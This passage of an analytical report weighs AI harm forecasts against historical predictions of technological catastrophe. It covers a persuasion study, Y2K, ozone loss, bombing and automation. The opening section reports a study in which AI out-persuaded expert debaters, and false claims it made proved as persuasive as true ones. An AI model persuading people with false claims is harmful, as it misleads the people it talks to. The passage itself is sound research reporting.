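Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and elsewhere have since run the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled persuaders, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*).

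In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, could prepare for three weeks and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI also moved opinion 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did.

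The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 at full speed and 12 when slowed. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

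In the fourth experiment, which used real money, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Talking to canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI can clearly beat trained people at persuasion, at least in text. But Narayanan and Kapoor made a narrower prediction. Donating a bonus cost participants at most a pound, and many people are glad to help children. The experiment didn't show that AI is better than a skilled swindler at talking people out of their savings, which is closer to what the prediction describes and which researchers could hardly test on real victims.

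The study also shows why a clear lead in capability can have a modest effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. The participants had also agreed to take part, and typically spent 14 minutes on a conversation about policy. A political campaign would have to get that much attention from people who had not volunteered, perhaps repeatedly.

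### Where the delay is now

Software development has adopted AI more than most fields, so it is a good place to look for the remaining delay. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Most of the gain in coding was therefore lost before it reached users, although code isn't the whole value of software and releases may have improved in ways that a count misses.

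Turning a working model into a product people can use clearly takes less time than it used to, and can now take days. Individuals also took up AI faster in its early years than they did the personal computer or the internet. Firms are adopting AI steadily, but there is no good evidence yet that they are reorganising around it faster than factories did around the electric motor. Four years is too soon to tell, because factories had few results to show after four years either.

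Forecasters who apply a historical lag to AI should therefore shorten the time allowed for adoption. They should keep most of the time allowed for organisations to reorganise around the technology, unless there is evidence that AI is doing the reorganising. Reorganisation takes up most of the wait for benefits such as higher national productivity, but a gang committing fraud with a copied voice may not need any.

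## Announced catastrophes from the telegraph to the internet

People who warn of quick harms from AI, such as fraud with copied voices, often hear that every generation has predicted disaster from new technology and been wrong. James Lewis makes this case in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, where he calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, draws a similar lesson from a shorter list of failed predictions. The website Pessimists Archive collects old newspaper clippings about such alarms, and the investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientist Andrew Ng have cited it in arguments about AI.

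These lists seldom explain why a predicted disaster didn't happen. The mechanism may have been false, which is the only case in which there was nothing to fear. The prediction may have exaggerated the size of the harm. It may have set the date too early, in which case the harm could still come. Another development may have removed a real danger, or people may have acted on the warning, as they did with ozone loss.

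The cases below are famous, and most of them are famous for failing, so the share that came true is not a base rate.

### Railways and the telegraph

The best-known warning about railways was probably made up. In the usual story, a Bavarian medical board advised the government in about 1835 to ban steam travel because the speed would give passengers "delirium furiosum", a raging madness. The board is also said to have wanted a six-foot fence along the track, because the sight of a passing train would madden onlookers.

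*Expertise Lost* (Joerges, 1994), a partly satirical article, traces this story through a long line of historians who copied it from one another, beginning with Heinrich von Treitschke. Hitler used it in *Mein Kampf* to mock experts. Another historian doubted it in 1920, and researchers later searched the Bavarian archives without finding the report. The transport archive in Nuremberg finally decided that the report had never existed. A book for the Bavarian railway's anniversary attributes a similar warning to a barber.

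Other railway stories are also doubtful. Dionysius Lardner, a popular lecturer on science, supposedly warned that passengers on fast trains would be unable to breathe. Computer History Museum's *Dionysius Lardner* repeats the story but limits the warning to tunnels, while Hooniverse's *Thursday Trivia* reports that there is no record that he held this opinion. Hooniverse is a motoring site and not much of an authority, but the people who repeat the quotation are responsible for producing the original.

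IFLScience's *People Once Believed That Women's Uteruses Would Fly Out On Speeding Trains* attributes the claim in its title to a modern interview with an anthropologist, who gave the dangerous speed as 50 miles an hour. IFLScience couldn't find a source for the speed, although some physicians of the time worried that travel could dislodge the womb.

The legends had a real fear behind them. In May 1858, Scientific American's *Wear of the System by Railway Traveling* mentioned a suspicion that express trains injured the mind, but gave no deadline or measure of the injury. It also described the work of Edward Smith, a London physician who measured how much air he breathed while riding in every class of carriage and on the engine. After 73 series of experiments, he concluded that five hours in first class tired the body about as much as six hours of sitting at home. The strain was greatest at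 30 to 40 miles an hour, rather than at the top speed of 55, and a stagecoach put more strain on the body over the same distance.

Smith had measured breathing, so his results didn't really test the suspicion, which was about the mind. Later experience showed that the mechanism was false, since passengers now routinely travel at more than three times his top speed without going mad.

Railways hurt people in other ways. On the opening day of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830, an engine ran over and killed a member of Parliament. In 1889, accidents killed one in 117 American trainmen and injured one in 12, according to American Heritage. At that rate, a trainman who worked for ten years had about an 8% chance of being killed on the job.

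Complaints about the telegraph were vaguer. On 19 August 1858, the New York Times called news from the first Atlantic cable "superficial, sudden, unsifted, too fast for the truth", as quoted in *Too fast for the truth*. Three days earlier, Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting had taken sixteen and a half hours to cross. According to American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred and Twenty-five Years Ago*, the line went dead on 1 September, and a new cable replaced it only in 1866. Enthusiasts were less accurate than the critics. An 1858 newspaper article in the Walt Whitman Archive predicted that the cable would bring "a Golden Age of peace on earth", but the American Civil War began less than three years later.

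In *American Nervousness* (1881), the neurologist George Beard blamed a supposed epidemic of nervous exhaustion partly on the telegraph, because merchants now had to worry about every change in distant prices as it happened. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody had counted cases before and after the telegraph arrived, and most Western doctors later abandoned the diagnosis. Beard's claim can't be scored as true or false because he specified neither a measure nor a date.

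These were mostly fears of illness and bad habits. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that popular fear of technology destroying civilisation began only after the First World War. The idea was older, however. Fressoz (2007), in *Beck Back in the 19th Century*, describes an 1855 French book by Eugène Huzar whose title means "The End of the World Through Science". Aircraft were the first technology to prompt a senior politician to voice this fear in Parliament.

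### Bombing from the air

On 10 November 1932, Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister who led the largest party in the government, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through". In *A Fear for the Future*, Baldwin (1932) calculated that because bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, the defenders of a large town would have to search sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles, perhaps full of cloud, for a few aircraft. He said the only defence was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

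Baldwin concluded that the next war would see European civilisation "wiped out", by air power more than by any other force. He gave no date, but he didn't think the war would come "just yet", according to Hansard (1932), the official record. He allowed for one escape, if the younger generation came to think bombing so evil that they gave it up. The Spectator (1932) called the speech a psychological triumph but asked whether he meant to propose abolishing flying. He seems to have softened the forecast in a later speech in Edinburgh, where he said that war would "probably" mean the end, according to *Fatal to Victors* (Papers Past).

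Government planners made numerical estimates based on the same fear. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social services, described these estimates in *The Expected Consequences* and, in *Arithmetic of Stress*, compared them with what happened.

| | Pre-war estimate | What happened in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Nearly 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Under 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
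| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities, 1940–41 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed or beyond repair | At least 500,000 in a year | 222,000 in the whole war |
| People made homeless | Largely overlooked | About 2.25 million by June 1941 |

The planners expected 1.2 million injuries in addition to the 600,000 deaths. They assumed 50 casualties per ton of bombs, so 1.8 million casualties would have required about 36,000 tons. Germany dropped nearly twice that on Britain over the whole war, about 71,000 tons, but killed or injured only about 295,000 civilians. The planners' main mistake was therefore overestimating the casualties per ton.

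They had taken the figure of 50 from a few raids on London in 1917–18. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where it came from, but they kept using it. The figure of 72 came from reports of raids on Barcelona in March 1938, in which 42 tons caused 3,000 casualties. Shelters, evacuation and Germany's failure to attack at the outbreak of war explain part of the difference between the estimates and the actual toll, but Titmuss thought the gap was far too wide for technical explanations alone.

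Psychiatrists expected mental casualties to outnumber physical ones by three to one, or three to four million cases in six months. The mass panic they feared never came. But the same people, using the same evidence, underestimated homelessness. For every civilian killed in the raids, another 35 lost the use of their homes, at least temporarily.

Other countries suffered far more from bombing. The historian Richard Overy puts civilian deaths in Europe at around 600,000. For Japan, 6th Bomb Group reproduces the official American figure of about 330,000 deaths, including the victims of the atomic bombs. Even so, bombing caused only a small percentage of the war's deaths, and European civilisation survived.

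Baldwin was right about the defences of 1932, as the introduction to a reprint, *The Air Threat*, points out. Radar, which British scientists began to develop in 1935, later helped fighters find bombers by day, although many bombers still got through at night. He was largely right about the mechanism, but he greatly exaggerated the effect of the bombs of his time. He also said that the possibilities of air warfare were incalculable, and a long war with atomic bombs on both sides might have come much closer to what he feared.

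### Machines and jobs

Economists were arguing about machines and employment by the late eighteenth century. The economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth summarise that debate in a post for LSE. Thomas Mortimer thought machines could put people out of work permanently. John Stuart Mill and David Ricardo were more optimistic overall but accepted that machines could cause temporary unemployment.

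Ricardo explained how in a chapter he added to his *Principles* in 1821. He imagined a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages. One year, half the workers build a machine worth £7,500 instead of making food and other necessaries. The other half produce only £7,500 of necessaries, and after the capitalist takes his usual £2,000 profit, £5,500 is left to support workers the next year. He is no poorer, because he also has the machine, but he can no longer employ everyone. Ricardo thought the extra output from machinery would usually create new savings and new work, though not necessarily at once.

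Neither he nor Mortimer gave a deadline. Mokyr and his colleagues found little evidence of widespread, lasting unemployment during the Industrial Revolution, when critics complained about long hours and child labour instead. But by many estimates, labourers' wages took more than a working lifetime to catch up with rising productivity. Some trades did disappear. Britain had more than 200,000 handloom weavers in cotton in the 1820s and only a few thousand by the 1860s. What Mortimer described happened within individual trades but not across the economy, because other industries were growing, so his warning of permanent mass unemployment was a false alarm.

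In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes described technological unemployment as a "new disease", though he thought it would be temporary. He expected that by 2030 the main problem would be how to fill our leisure. This differs from Lewis's account, which cites Keynes as noting that fears of automation had proved wrong in every instance.

In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. One of the three revolutions it described was "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The group expected cybernation to produce almost unlimited output with less and less human labour, and proposed that the government guarantee everyone an income. They gave no date for mass unemployment but thought the change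 had already begun.

American unemployment fell from an average of 5.2% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, and employers have since added tens of millions of jobs, many filled by women. The memorandum was therefore wrong about the near future, and its reasoning left out new kinds of work. But the share of American men aged 25 to 54 who were working or looking for work has fallen, from about 97% in 1964 to about 89% in recent years. Economists disagree about the reasons, and automation is only one possible cause.

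The most quoted figure in the modern debate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged whether each of 70 occupations could be fully automated. Frey and Osborne then trained an algorithm on those judgements and used it to score 702 occupations by how much each depended on dexterity, creativity and social skill. They classed occupations scoring above 70% as high risk.

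Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, "perhaps" within a decade or two, but not how many of those jobs employers would actually automate. In this report's terms, their estimate concerned capability rather than societal impact. Newspapers often reported it as a forecast that 47% of jobs would disappear.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn checked the method in a 2016 paper for the OECD. They looked at what individual workers reported doing, because people with the same job title often do different things. Their estimate for the United States was 9%. In 2019 Michael Coelli and Jeff Borland tested Frey and Osborne's scores against what happened to each occupation between 2013 and 2018. They found that the scores added nothing to older forecasts based on how routine a job was.

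American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 156 million in 2023, so the newspapers' version has not come true so far. The original estimate, which extended to about 2033, is harder to judge because a job that a machine could do may still exist for years.

### Ehrlich's famine

In 1964 the New Republic announced that the world had entered an age of famine, according to Lewis. The biologist Paul Ehrlich made this fear famous in *The Population Bomb* (1968), where he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He argued that population was growing faster than farmers could increase the food supply, especially in poor countries, and he doubted that India could feed another 200 million people by 1980.

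Famines in the 1970s, notably in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, killed a few million people in all. War and government policy caused much of the starvation. The world's population still grew by more than a fifth over the decade, and the average person had slightly more to eat at the end of it.

Most of the difference came from the green revolution, in which farmers in Asia and Latin America planted new high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice and used more fertiliser and irrigation. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. These changes removed the problem, or at least postponed it well beyond Ehrlich's deadline.

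Ehrlich could have foreseen some of this. The agronomist Norman Borlaug had been breeding the new wheats in Mexico since the 1940s, and an American official had already used the phrase "green revolution" in a speech in March 1968. Ehrlich's defenders also can't easily argue that his warning prevented the famine, because he had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now".

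### Self-replicating nanomachines

The engineer Eric Drexler imagined a different kind of runaway growth in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He proposed that engineers might one day build "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that put objects together atom by atom. An assembler that could also copy itself would multiply very quickly. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, the number after *t* seconds would be:

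N(t) = 2^(t / 1,000)

If each machine copied itself every 1,000 seconds, one machine would become 2^36, or about 69 billion, in ten hours. In less than two days, the machines would outweigh the Earth if they never ran short of materials. Drexler knew they would run short, but he feared that tough replicators might escape and consume living things for raw material. This became known as the "grey goo" problem. He did not say when it might happen.

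Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, April 2000) that the breakthrough leading to molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years. He also wanted researchers to give up some kinds of work on nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics.

The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected in 2001 that a machine's "fingers" would be too fat to handle single atoms in such a small space, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that living cells already build complex molecules without fingers of that kind. Some bacteria can double in 20 minutes, close to Drexler's 1,000 seconds, which shows that fast replication is possible. But they run out of food long before their total mass becomes large, though Drexler thought that artificial replicators might be able to eat what bacteria can't.

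Joy's 20 years ended in 2020 without a general-purpose assembler, so his date was too early at best. Drexler had changed his emphasis in 2004, when he and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers wouldn't need free-roaming replicators because small fixed factories would be safer and more efficient. Their argument doesn't prove that such replicators are impossible to build. We still can't tell whether grey goo is impossible or only far off, and another decade without it wouldn't settle the question.

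### Nuclear terrorism

In *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004), Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, judged that, "on the current path", a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the following decade was more likely than not. He feared that a group such as al-Qaeda would steal or buy a bomb, or enough highly enriched uranium to make one, and smuggle it into an American city.

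No such attack had happened by 2014, and none has happened since. This counts against Allison's judgement, but less than it may seem. Suppose a reader in 2004 thought the true risk for the decade was equally likely to be 55%, roughly Allison's view, or 5%. The chance of a decade without an attack would be 45% in the first case and 95% in the second. Seeing no attack would therefore lower the reader's probability that Allison was right from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.95), or about 32%.

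The political scientist John Mueller thought the risk was tiny. He listed about 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome, from finding the material to setting off the bomb. Even with a 50% chance at each, their chance of overcoming all of them would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. This calculation assumes the obstacles are independent, but a group skilled enough to overcome the first ten would probably have a better than even chance at the eleventh. The real figure should therefore be higher, though nobody knows by how much. Mueller's figure also applies to a single attempt, while Allison was considering every group that might try over ten years.

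Allison's forecast failed by its deadline, but he had made it conditional on "the current path," and in the years after his book governments removed or secured much of the most poorly guarded material. The reason the forecast failed is still disputed. Without knowing how close any group had come to getting the material, we can't tell whether he exaggerated the danger or described one that these measures reduced.

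### The collapse of the internet

Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the networking technology Ethernet, predicted in his weekly column for the magazine InfoWorld on 4 December 1995 that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse" (archived by Elon University). He gave 11 reasons. One was that the internet coped badly with overloads and that users' flat fees could never finance enough new capacity. The 1995 Blog (2015) also mentions security breaches and the demand for video. Metcalfe repeated the forecast in a March 1996 column, reproduced in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory* (Khare, 1996), and promised to eat the original column if he was wrong.

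In April 1997, Metcalfe kept his promise to eat his column predicting the internet's collapse, using a bowl and a spoon in front of about 1,000 people at a conference in Santa Clara, California. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) explained that he had scored himself on the fact that the internet had avoided a "gigalapse", a single outage with a billion lost user-hours. The largest outage of 1996, at the internet provider AOL in August, had resulted in 118 million. He apologised, but wrote, "I stand by my story," and thought that users had been lucky.

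He apparently reached the AOL figure by counting every subscriber for the whole outage, including those who were asleep. The outage lasted about 19 hours and AOL had roughly 6.2 million subscribers, which gives 118 million subscriber-hours. Even with this generous count, the worst failure of the year reached only about an eighth of his threshold.

Gigalapses have happened since. In October 2021 a maintenance error took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for about six hours. Nearly three billion people used at least one of them on a typical day, so Metcalfe's method gives more than 15 gigalapses. Hardly anyone would say the internet collapsed that day. A fixed number of lost user-hours becomes easier to reach as users increase, so it was a poor measure of collapse.

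Bradner (1997), in *Was Bob a year too early?*, raised a more basic objection, that the internet is a collection of separate networks, and serious trouble in some of them, which is certain to happen, is very different from the whole internet failing. Metcalfe predicted a gigalapse too early and greatly exaggerated its size. He was right that growth would strain the network, but companies could pay for more capacity after all, which removed much of the problem.

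### Were the doomsayers partly right?

The blogger algon33 looked at warnings usually listed as foolish and concluded that "the doomers were right", at least about many of the changes they expected. Machines put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses helped spread revolutionary ideas. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people now recite epic poems by heart.

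Of these examples, the decline of the handloom weavers is well documented, but algon33 gives no figures for the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. He also accepts that the warnings were "not wholly correct" and that most of the inventions were worth having. Still, Lewis's claim that every panic proved wrong is true only if we ignore all but the largest predicted harms.

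The verdict can change completely depending on which harm the speaker had in mind.

| Warning about | Verdict on the larger harm | Verdict on the smaller harm |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Loss of wisdom: no clear evidence | Less memorising: true |
| Bombing | End of European civilisation: exaggerated | Mass killing of civilians in cities: true |
| Machines in the Industrial Revolution | Permanent mass unemployment: false alarm | Loss of skilled hand trades: true |
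| Population growth | Hundreds of millions starving in the 1970s: false alarm | Damage to other species: true |
| The internet | Total collapse in 1996: false alarm | Large outages: true |

A speaker should get credit for a harm in the last column only if he predicted it. Baldwin qualifies, because he said plainly that bombers would kill civilians in their towns. Ehrlich's book also warned about damage to nature. Those who predicted that railways would cause madness deserve no credit for the trainmen killed in accidents.

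People also disagree about whether a change is a harm. Most of us would not give up books to recover the memories of ancient poets, but a poet of the time might have thought books were not worth the loss. Opinions about work have almost reversed. Mokyr and his colleagues point out that workers once resented the factory's fixed hours and strict discipline, while critics now worry that gig work is too irregular. A weaver who lost his trade in 1830 could reasonably call the power loom a catastrophe, even though it gave millions of people cheaper cloth.

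How a harm is measured can affect whether a forecast counts as correct as much as which harm is chosen. Lewis's list of failures includes a commentator's 2019 forecast that another pandemic would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. Lewis counts this as wrong because COVID-19 killed 7 million people over three years, but that figure includes only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization compared total deaths with the number expected in normal years and estimated about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Some estimates for the whole pandemic are above 20 million, which would make the commentator right.

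## Warnings that changed what people did

Robert Metcalfe predicted in a column that the internet would collapse. It did not, even though hardly anyone had acted on his warning. Other warnings led to years of expensive work. When the feared date passed without a disaster, people argued about whether the work had prevented one or had never been needed.

Successful prevention is easy to mistake for waste, because people see what it cost but not the harm it avoided. Harremoës, Gee and colleagues (2001) point out in *Late lessons from early warnings* that the costs of preventing a harm are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. An American who looked only at the United States might have thought Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market for nothing, but the birth defects in West Germany, where the drug was sold, showed what she had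 prevented.

But anyone whose prediction has failed can claim that it failed because people listened. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a danger is real, and that the preventive work would stop a real danger nine times out of ten. A quiet outcome is then 90% likely if the danger was real and certain if it wasn't. After a quiet outcome, the reader should think:

P(danger was real) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

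The quiet outcome is only weak evidence of a false alarm, and it can't show that the work succeeded. The outcome in a similar country that did no such work would be much more informative. If a real danger had only a 10% chance of causing no harm there, a quiet outcome would cut the probability that the danger was real from 50% to about 9%.

Four checks can help to distinguish an averted harm from a false alarm.

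| Check | Suggests an averted harm | Suggests a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable places that did little | They suffered | They were fine |
| Small failures of the predicted kind | They occurred, mostly where people had done least | None occurred, although people were looking |
| Independent tests of the mechanism | It worked as the warning described | It was absent or very weak |
| Size and timing of the action | It dealt with most of the danger in time | It was too small or too late to explain the outcome |

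The second check works only if somebody is looking for evidence. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* describes how the British government reassured people about BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle, by citing a lack of evidence when nobody was trying to collect any.

### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive storage space by recording years with two digits, and many of their programs were still running in the 1990s. In 2000, such a program might read "00" as 1900. In *Y2K Book* (1998), the economist Edward Yardeni warned that a global recession might start in January 2000, last at least 12 months and perhaps be as severe as the one in 1973–74. Others expected power and water supplies to fail, because so much equipment contained chips that tracked the date.

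The United States spent about $100 billion preparing for Y2K, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Worldwide estimates range from about $300 billion to $500 billion, and the committee attributes the top figure to a Newsweek journalist.

Tests before the date confirmed that the fault was real. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant forward to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, also describes a Swedish nuclear reactor that shut down in a similar test. (He had led this work at the consultancy Deloitte, so he had an interest in defending it.)

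However, the fault turned out to be rare in machinery. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three of them. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested a rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

Hundreds of failures still occurred after the date change, most of them trivial. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for a hundred years. A much more serious error occurred in Britain, where a laboratory program miscalculated women's ages and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome.

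Accounts of the failures don't always agree. Thomas lists 15 reactor shutdowns worldwide, some in the United States, whereas the Senate Special Committee mentions only minor faults in non-safety systems at seven American plants. Nobody has a full count, because companies had little reason to publicise faults they had already fixed. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although news services had found some in those countries.

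The best evidence that Y2K was a false alarm comes from places that did little to prepare. Quiggin (2005) points out in *The Y2K scare* that Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, yet Italy came through almost unharmed, as did small businesses and schools that had made few repairs. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had been a sceptic before 2000, so he was also defending his own record.

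Italy had done more than its critics thought, though. According to Goodwin in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?*, the £1.6 million that newspapers reported as the Italian government's total spending was just the cost of running its coordination office. A better comparison divides each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how many computers it had. This gives $195 per line for the United States, $97 for Italy and $38 for Venezuela. The real gap was probably wider, because Americans had done much of their work before 1999.

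Late starters could also buy better tools. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up with help from the United Nations, reports that fixing a line of mainframe code cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and later only a few cents. Some organisations turned their clocks back instead. Quiggin asks why Australia didn't wait too, if waiting was so cheap. Part of the answer is that somebody had to pay to develop the tools.

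Quiggin's stronger argument is that most organisations could have waited for something to break and then fixed it. Surveys found that over 70% of companies had Y2K failures before 2000, and the public noticed almost none of them. He made an exception for critical systems that have to run continuously, where he favoured vigorous repairs. He therefore disagrees with the defenders of Y2K work mainly about how much of it was necessary.

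The research company IDC estimated that exaggerating the Y2K problem cost $70 billion, as Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald. That is about a fifth of IDC's estimate of worldwide Y2K spending. The head of New Zealand's Y2K commission objected that IDC had based the $70 billion figure on countries such as Russia and Vietnam, which depended less on computers.

John Koskinen, who coordinated the American Y2K effort, took the smooth date change as a sign that the repairs had worked, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute. He was probably right that they worked, but the evidence for this comes from tests rather than from the smooth date change.

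Repairs probably averted widespread failures in payroll, billing and stock control (about 85% confidence). Tests confirmed that the fault could cause such failures, and the repairs reached most of the important systems. The predicted collapse of power and water supplies was probably a false alarm (about 90% confidence), because so few chips had the fault. The percentages in these verdicts are judgements, not calculations. The recession Yardeni predicted is harder to classify, because whether it would have happened depends on how quickly businesses would have fixed thousands of simultaneous failures.

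### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which reacts with ozone:

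Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss, and the predictions kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979 and only 2–4% in 1984. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses were growing. A sceptic in 1984 could reasonably have said the scare was fading.

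The next year, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. No one had predicted this hole. According to the European Environment Agency, no one had even recognised that it was possible, and the scientists discovered it by luck during research with another purpose. Molina and Rowland had named the right chemicals but had not foreseen the reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds that did the worst damage. In 1987, measurements from aircraft flown into the hole showed that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide (the ClO above) rose.

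That September, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later strengthened it to end nearly all production. Chlorine from these gases in the lower atmosphere peaked in the early 1990s and has fallen since.

All countries share one atmosphere, so researchers can't compare ozone loss in countries that regulated CFCs with loss in countries that didn't, and have to use models instead. In 2009 Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world that had never regulated CFCs and similar gases, in which production grew by 3% a year. That world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern mid-latitudes in summer.

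The figure for 2065 depends on the assumption that production would grow 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. People might have cut back without a treaty once they learned about the ozone hole, so that figure is much less certain than the conclusion that losses would have grown. Even constant production would have raised CFC levels in the air for decades, because the main CFCs last about 50 to 100 years.

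In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, had risen since 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted. The episode showed that production could resume where enforcement was weak, and that monitoring stations could detect it.

It is more than 95% likely that the warning about the ozone layer was true and that most of the harm was averted. Harremoës and colleagues still expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the following 50 years among people who had grown up under a thinner ozone layer.

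### Genetic engineering and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumours in hamsters. Colleagues pointed out that the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, has relatives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked laboratories everywhere to pause certain kinds of work until somebody had assessed the risk.

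About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated danger, and that laboratories should not yet attempt the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into rules, which set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Riskier experiments also needed weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

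Scientists then tested the mechanism. When volunteers swallowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, it usually disappeared within days, because it had been out of the human gut for so long that it had lost much of its ability to live there. In another experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. The virus itself was far more infectious. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the rules in 1979 and several more times in the early 1980s, until most of this work needed little more than ordinary good practice.

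Relaxing the rules lets us see what happened without strict containment, a comparison we don't have for ozone. If strict containment had been preventing a disaster, accidents should have followed once thousands of laboratories stopped using it. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the routine gene-splicing that worried Berg and his colleagues. The fear about routine work was therefore probably a false alarm (about 90% confidence).

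This doesn't make the pause foolish, because Berg's group had said they didn't know how large the risk was, and the tests that answered the question came later. The verdict also doesn't cover experiments that deliberately make a virus more infectious, or biological weapons, which the organisers left off the agenda.

### Nuclear war

In December 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told a meeting of American scientists that it was certain some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the philosopher Bertrand Russell told British readers in a leaflet that they were going to die within a few weeks. President Kennedy later put the chance that the crisis would have ended in war at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen.

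What Snow and Russell predicted did not happen by the deadlines they set. Kennedy's estimate could still have been right, because an event with a one-in-three chance usually doesn't happen.

Small failures of the predicted kind did happen. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes, the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

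False alarms in the warning systems came closer to starting the war that Russell feared. On 9 November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system showed five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a malfunction. Sunlight on clouds had apparently set off the alarm.

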